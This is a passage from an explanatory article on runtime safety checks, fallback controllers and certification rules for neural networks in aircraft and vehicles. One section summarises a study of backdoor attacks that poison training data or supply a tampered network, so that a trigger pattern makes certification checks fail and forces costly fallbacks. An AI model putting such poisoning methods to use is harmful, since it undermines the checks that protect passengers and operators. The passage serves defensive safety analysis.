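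| Right | 1,972 | 51.6% | 367 of 955 | 9 | 63.2% |
| All | 11,108 | 70.0% | 1,143 of 3,333 | 840 | 76.0% |

The check caught about a third of the heading errors overall, but its value depended on the plane's direction. When the plane was heading left, 108 of the 110 rejected estimates were correct, so the check did slightly more harm than good. When the plane was heading right, 367 of the 376 rejected estimates were wrong.

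That difference matters because, in the model, more than 99 percent of the planes that leave the taxiway leave it on the right. The network recognises left headings well enough for the controller to correct them, but it misses nearly half of right headings. If the check had caught the same number of errors, but on images where the controller would have recovered anyway, accuracy would have been the same and the plane would have been hardly any safer.

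### Reading the camera again

If every new image is an independent draw, the probability of ten failures in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. At 20 control steps a second, the system would abort about once every 400 hours of taxiing.

Pictures taken a few milliseconds apart are far from independent. Suppose the plane spends 1 percent of its time in fog, where 90 percent of images fail, and that the failure rate in clear conditions is slightly below 17.9 percent, so the overall rate is still 17.9 percent. In fog, the probability of ten failures in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent. Averaged over all conditions, it is about 3.5 in 1,000, which is 100,000 times the earlier figure. Aborting in fog may well be right, but a designer who relied on the earlier figure would not have planned for it. If the new picture is identical to the old one, the rules give the same verdict, so rereading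 doesn't help.

The same assumption affects the probability of leaving the taxiway. In the model, the network's errors are independent from one move to the next, so the controller usually gets a chance to correct them. A tyre mark that looks like a centre line could cause errors for many frames, which would make three wrong commands in a row much more likely than they are in the model.

Rereading also takes no time in the model, so the plane stays in place until an image passes. If each reading took 50 milliseconds, ten would take half a second, during which a plane taxiing at 5 metres per second and heading 35 degrees off course would move 1.4 metres sideways. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that the system could also slow down or notify an operator when it reaches the limit, since repeated failures may indicate a broken sensor or bad weather.

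Four of the same researchers later studied sequences of estimates instead. In *Assumption Generation for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, published in the conference proceedings *Runtime Verification* (Katsaros and Nenzi, 2023), they remove the network from the model and calculate which sequences of outputs would keep the plane safe. A monitor can then raise an alarm when the actual outputs depart from those sequences. It can ignore errors from which the controller can recover, and its guarantee does not depend on any probability. The guarantee does assume that the models of the plane and the controller are accurate. Because the monitor uses past outputs, it is not a pointwise check.

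### How alarms add up

At 20 frames a second, even a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent produces 72 false alarms an hour. Limiting them to one an hour would require a rate of 0.0014 percent. At the same frame rate, TaxiNet's check would reject an average of 3.6 images a second, which is too often for an aircraft to stop at every rejection.

Many systems therefore respond only after several failures in a row. Suppose that a check rejects 0.1 percent of correct outputs and 34 percent of wrong ones, and that its results are independent from frame to frame. The last column of the table shows how long the system takes, on average, to react to a persistent error.

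| Failures in a row required | False alarms | Time to react |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 an hour | 0.15 s |
| 2 | one in 14 hours | 0.6 s |
| 3 | one in 14,000 hours | 1.9 s |

Most of the delay comes from the low catch rate. A check that caught every error would need only two extra frames, or 0.1 seconds, to reach three failures in a row. One that catches a third of them usually passes a frame before reaching three, which restarts the count. During the 1.9-second delay, a vehicle moving at 10 metres per second travels about 19 metres. A rule that requires three failures among the last ten frames reacts sooner but raises more false alarms.

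The benefit in the middle column also shrinks when failures cluster. If each false alarm has a 50 percent chance of being followed by another on the next frame, the 72 false alarms an hour form about 36 groups. Half of these reach two failures and a quarter reach three, so the system would respond wrongly 18 times an hour under the rule of two and 9 times under the rule of three. Developers can find the real figures only by recording long, continuous drives, because a test set of separate images contains no information about clustering.

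### Handing over to a backup

If the failures persist, something other than the network has to control the vehicle. Engineers call this general approach run-time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a filter between the machine and a main controller that no one has fully verified. The filter leaves safe commands unchanged and replaces or modifies unsafe ones.

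Their example is an F-16 whose student pilot passed out in a tight turn in May 2016. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A system called Auto GCAS detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The main controller here was a human, but the filter would work the same way with a neural network because it does not depend on how the main controller chooses commands.

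One form of run-time assurance is the Simplex architecture mentioned earlier, in which a switching program decides whether a complex main controller or a simple, verified backup is in control. In one common version, each cycle works as follows:

1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The switching program calculates where the vehicle could be by the next decision if it carried out that command.
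3. If the backup could still keep the vehicle safe from all of those states, the command goes through. Otherwise the backup takes over.

Other designs adjust the main controller's command as little as possible instead of replacing it, which avoids abrupt changes.

The switch has to happen while the backup can still recover. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish states that break no safety rule from states in which the vehicle can go on obeying the rules. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not yet hit anything, but no controller can prevent the crash. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If the switching program takes one 50-millisecond period to compute its result and the next result is one period away, it must act while the car is still at least 27 metres from the obstacle. Waiting for three failures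 in a row raises this distance to at least 29 metres.

Auto GCAS can wait until the last safe moment because it uses the aircraft's height and speed to predict when recovery will become impossible. But a pointwise check can fail at any time, so the vehicle must always be in a state from which the backup could take over, even while every output is passing. In the example, the car should never drive so fast that its stopping distance exceeds the stretch of road last confirmed to be clear.

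The backup also can't rely on the rejected output. Braking in a straight line requires no position estimate, which makes it a good backup for a slow plane on a taxiway. Steering back to the centre line would need a separate source of position, such as satellite navigation. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its backup has to keep it flying.

The system also needs a rule for returning control to the network. If the network regained control after a single pass, control could alternate several times a second. Requiring 20 passes in a row would delay the switch by at least a second at 20 frames a second, and by much longer if the check often fails. At TaxiNet's pass rate of 82.1 percent, and assuming independent images, 20 passes in a row would take about 14 seconds on average, even if nothing was wrong.

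The design lets engineers retrain the network without verifying the backup again. However, Hobbs and colleagues warn that the proof covers a mathematical model of the vehicle, which may differ from the real vehicle. They also warn that run-time assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.

### A planned flight test

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses the safety of a proposed flight test in which two aircraft fly in formation. The candidate aircraft are the X-62 VISTA and a Learjet, both of which can imitate the behaviour of other planes. The system must keep the flight safe through any reasonable turn or change of speed by the lead aircraft.

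The plan includes other safeguards besides run-time assurance. The team tries every scenario in simulation first, and no other aircraft may be close except one taking photographs. If conditions go outside the expected range, the human pilots of both aircraft take control and end the test. Such a test can show whether the switching works in a real aircraft, but because the pilots step in, it shows less about performance in unexpected conditions.

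### Attacks that force the fallback

An attacker can do harm just by making the check fail, even if no wrong output gets past it. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) demonstrated this on networks with robustness certificates in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*. A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker hides in a network during training and later triggers with a chosen pattern. In the paper, the trigger was a white 4-by-4-pixel square in the corner of an image. On a real traffic sign, it could be a sticker.

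In one version, the attacker can only add images to the training data. Lorenz and colleagues added 1 percent of images with the trigger and random labels. The network can't learn a consistent answer for such images, so its margins on them are small and the certificate fails. In a second version, the attacker trains the network and sells it to the victim, so they can directly optimise it to fail certification on triggered images but still label them correctly.

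The table shows the percentage of test images that a linear bound certified, with ε in the maximum norm.

| Attack and network | ε | Normal images | Images with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added images, MNIST, ordinary training | 0.02 | 86.6% | 15.6% |
| Added images, MNIST, certified training | 0.02 | 97.2% | 33.8% |
| Added images, MNIST, certified training | 0.05 | 94.8% | 93.6% |
| Added images, traffic signs, certified training | 0.005 | 82.2% | 40.8% |
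| Attacker trains the network, MNIST | 0.05 | 94.1% | 0.0% |

A test on normal images would not reveal any of these backdoors. The third row is arguably the worst result for a runtime check, even though it looks like a success for certified training. Accuracy on triggered images averaged 8.8 percent over the five values of ε in the experiment, so most of the labels certified at ε = 0.05 must have been wrong. The check would have passed these errors without using the fallback.

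When the attack does force the fallback, the cost depends on how much slower or less accurate the fallback is. Lorenz and colleagues write the average cost per input as

cost of the network + (share of inputs that fail) × (cost of the fallback).

Suppose the fallback is a remote operator who needs 30 seconds per case. A fleet of 100 vehicles that each call once an hour creates 50 minutes of work an hour, which one person can just manage. If an attacker makes every vehicle call ten times an hour, the fleet needs at least nine operators. A fallback to a slower check is equally vulnerable to this attack. In the earlier example of a cascade with a 10-second solver, the average time was 80 milliseconds because few inputs reached the solver. An attacker who makes every input reach the solver raises the average to 10 seconds.

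Existing defences did little against the attack:

- Removing the least active neurons of the MNIST network in the first row raised the certified share of triggered images from 15.6 to at most 38 percent.
- A method called Neural Cleanse looks for a small change that pushes every image into one particular class. It found nothing, because random labels favour no class.
- Another detector compares how strongly a suspected trigger changes each class score. It also failed, because the scores all changed by similar amounts.

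Lorenz and colleagues recommend designing the fallback to handle every input, not just the occasional difficult one. A car, for example, must be able to stop safely, or continue safely in some reduced way, even if the network never produces another usable output. They would also like a proven limit on how often an attacker can make the check fail, but no one had proved one.

### What regulators ask for

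Aviation rules for such systems are still unfinished. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in November 2025, which it presents as a response to the requirements of the EU's AI Act. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), a second proposal was due in 2026.

EASA also publishes more technical guidance in a series of concept papers. The March 2024 issue covers AI that assists people or works with them under their oversight, and includes a chapter on mitigating safety risks. A proposed new issue from June 2026 adds advanced automation, in which the human may be remote or absent during the operation (EASA, 2026). A person cannot be the immediate fallback when no one is present. The consultation on that issue closed on 12 August 2026.

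The requirement most relevant to runtime checks concerns the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is allowed to operate. A domain might specify daylight hours, an altitude range and a maximum amount of rain. Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, summarise certification guidance as requiring that environmental conditions be monitored during operation and checked to confirm that they match the training data. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes how developers can define an operational design domain in line with EASA's guidance.

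A system needs to monitor its domain and also check each output. A clock and a rain sensor can confirm that a flight is within its permitted conditions, but the runway detector described earlier was still wrong on a fifth of clean images. A pointwise check may also pass an output in conditions that the developers never tested.

In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) suggests that regulators ask developers, among other things, how their system detects falling performance and changes in its data after deployment, and whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal conditions. EASA warns that simply putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. The paper sets no required catch rate or limit on false alarms, so developers have to derive these figures from their own system's safety assessment.

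The main industry standard for machine learning in aircraft is also late. Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are writing it together as ARP6983 and ED-324. In August 2025, they expected to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). It is still a draft, and the target date on EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, is now 31 December 2026. Supporting documents, including one on use cases, are due in June 2027.

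ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024, already covers the safety of AI in road vehicles throughout development and operation. It is a "publicly available specification", which has a lower status than a full international standard.
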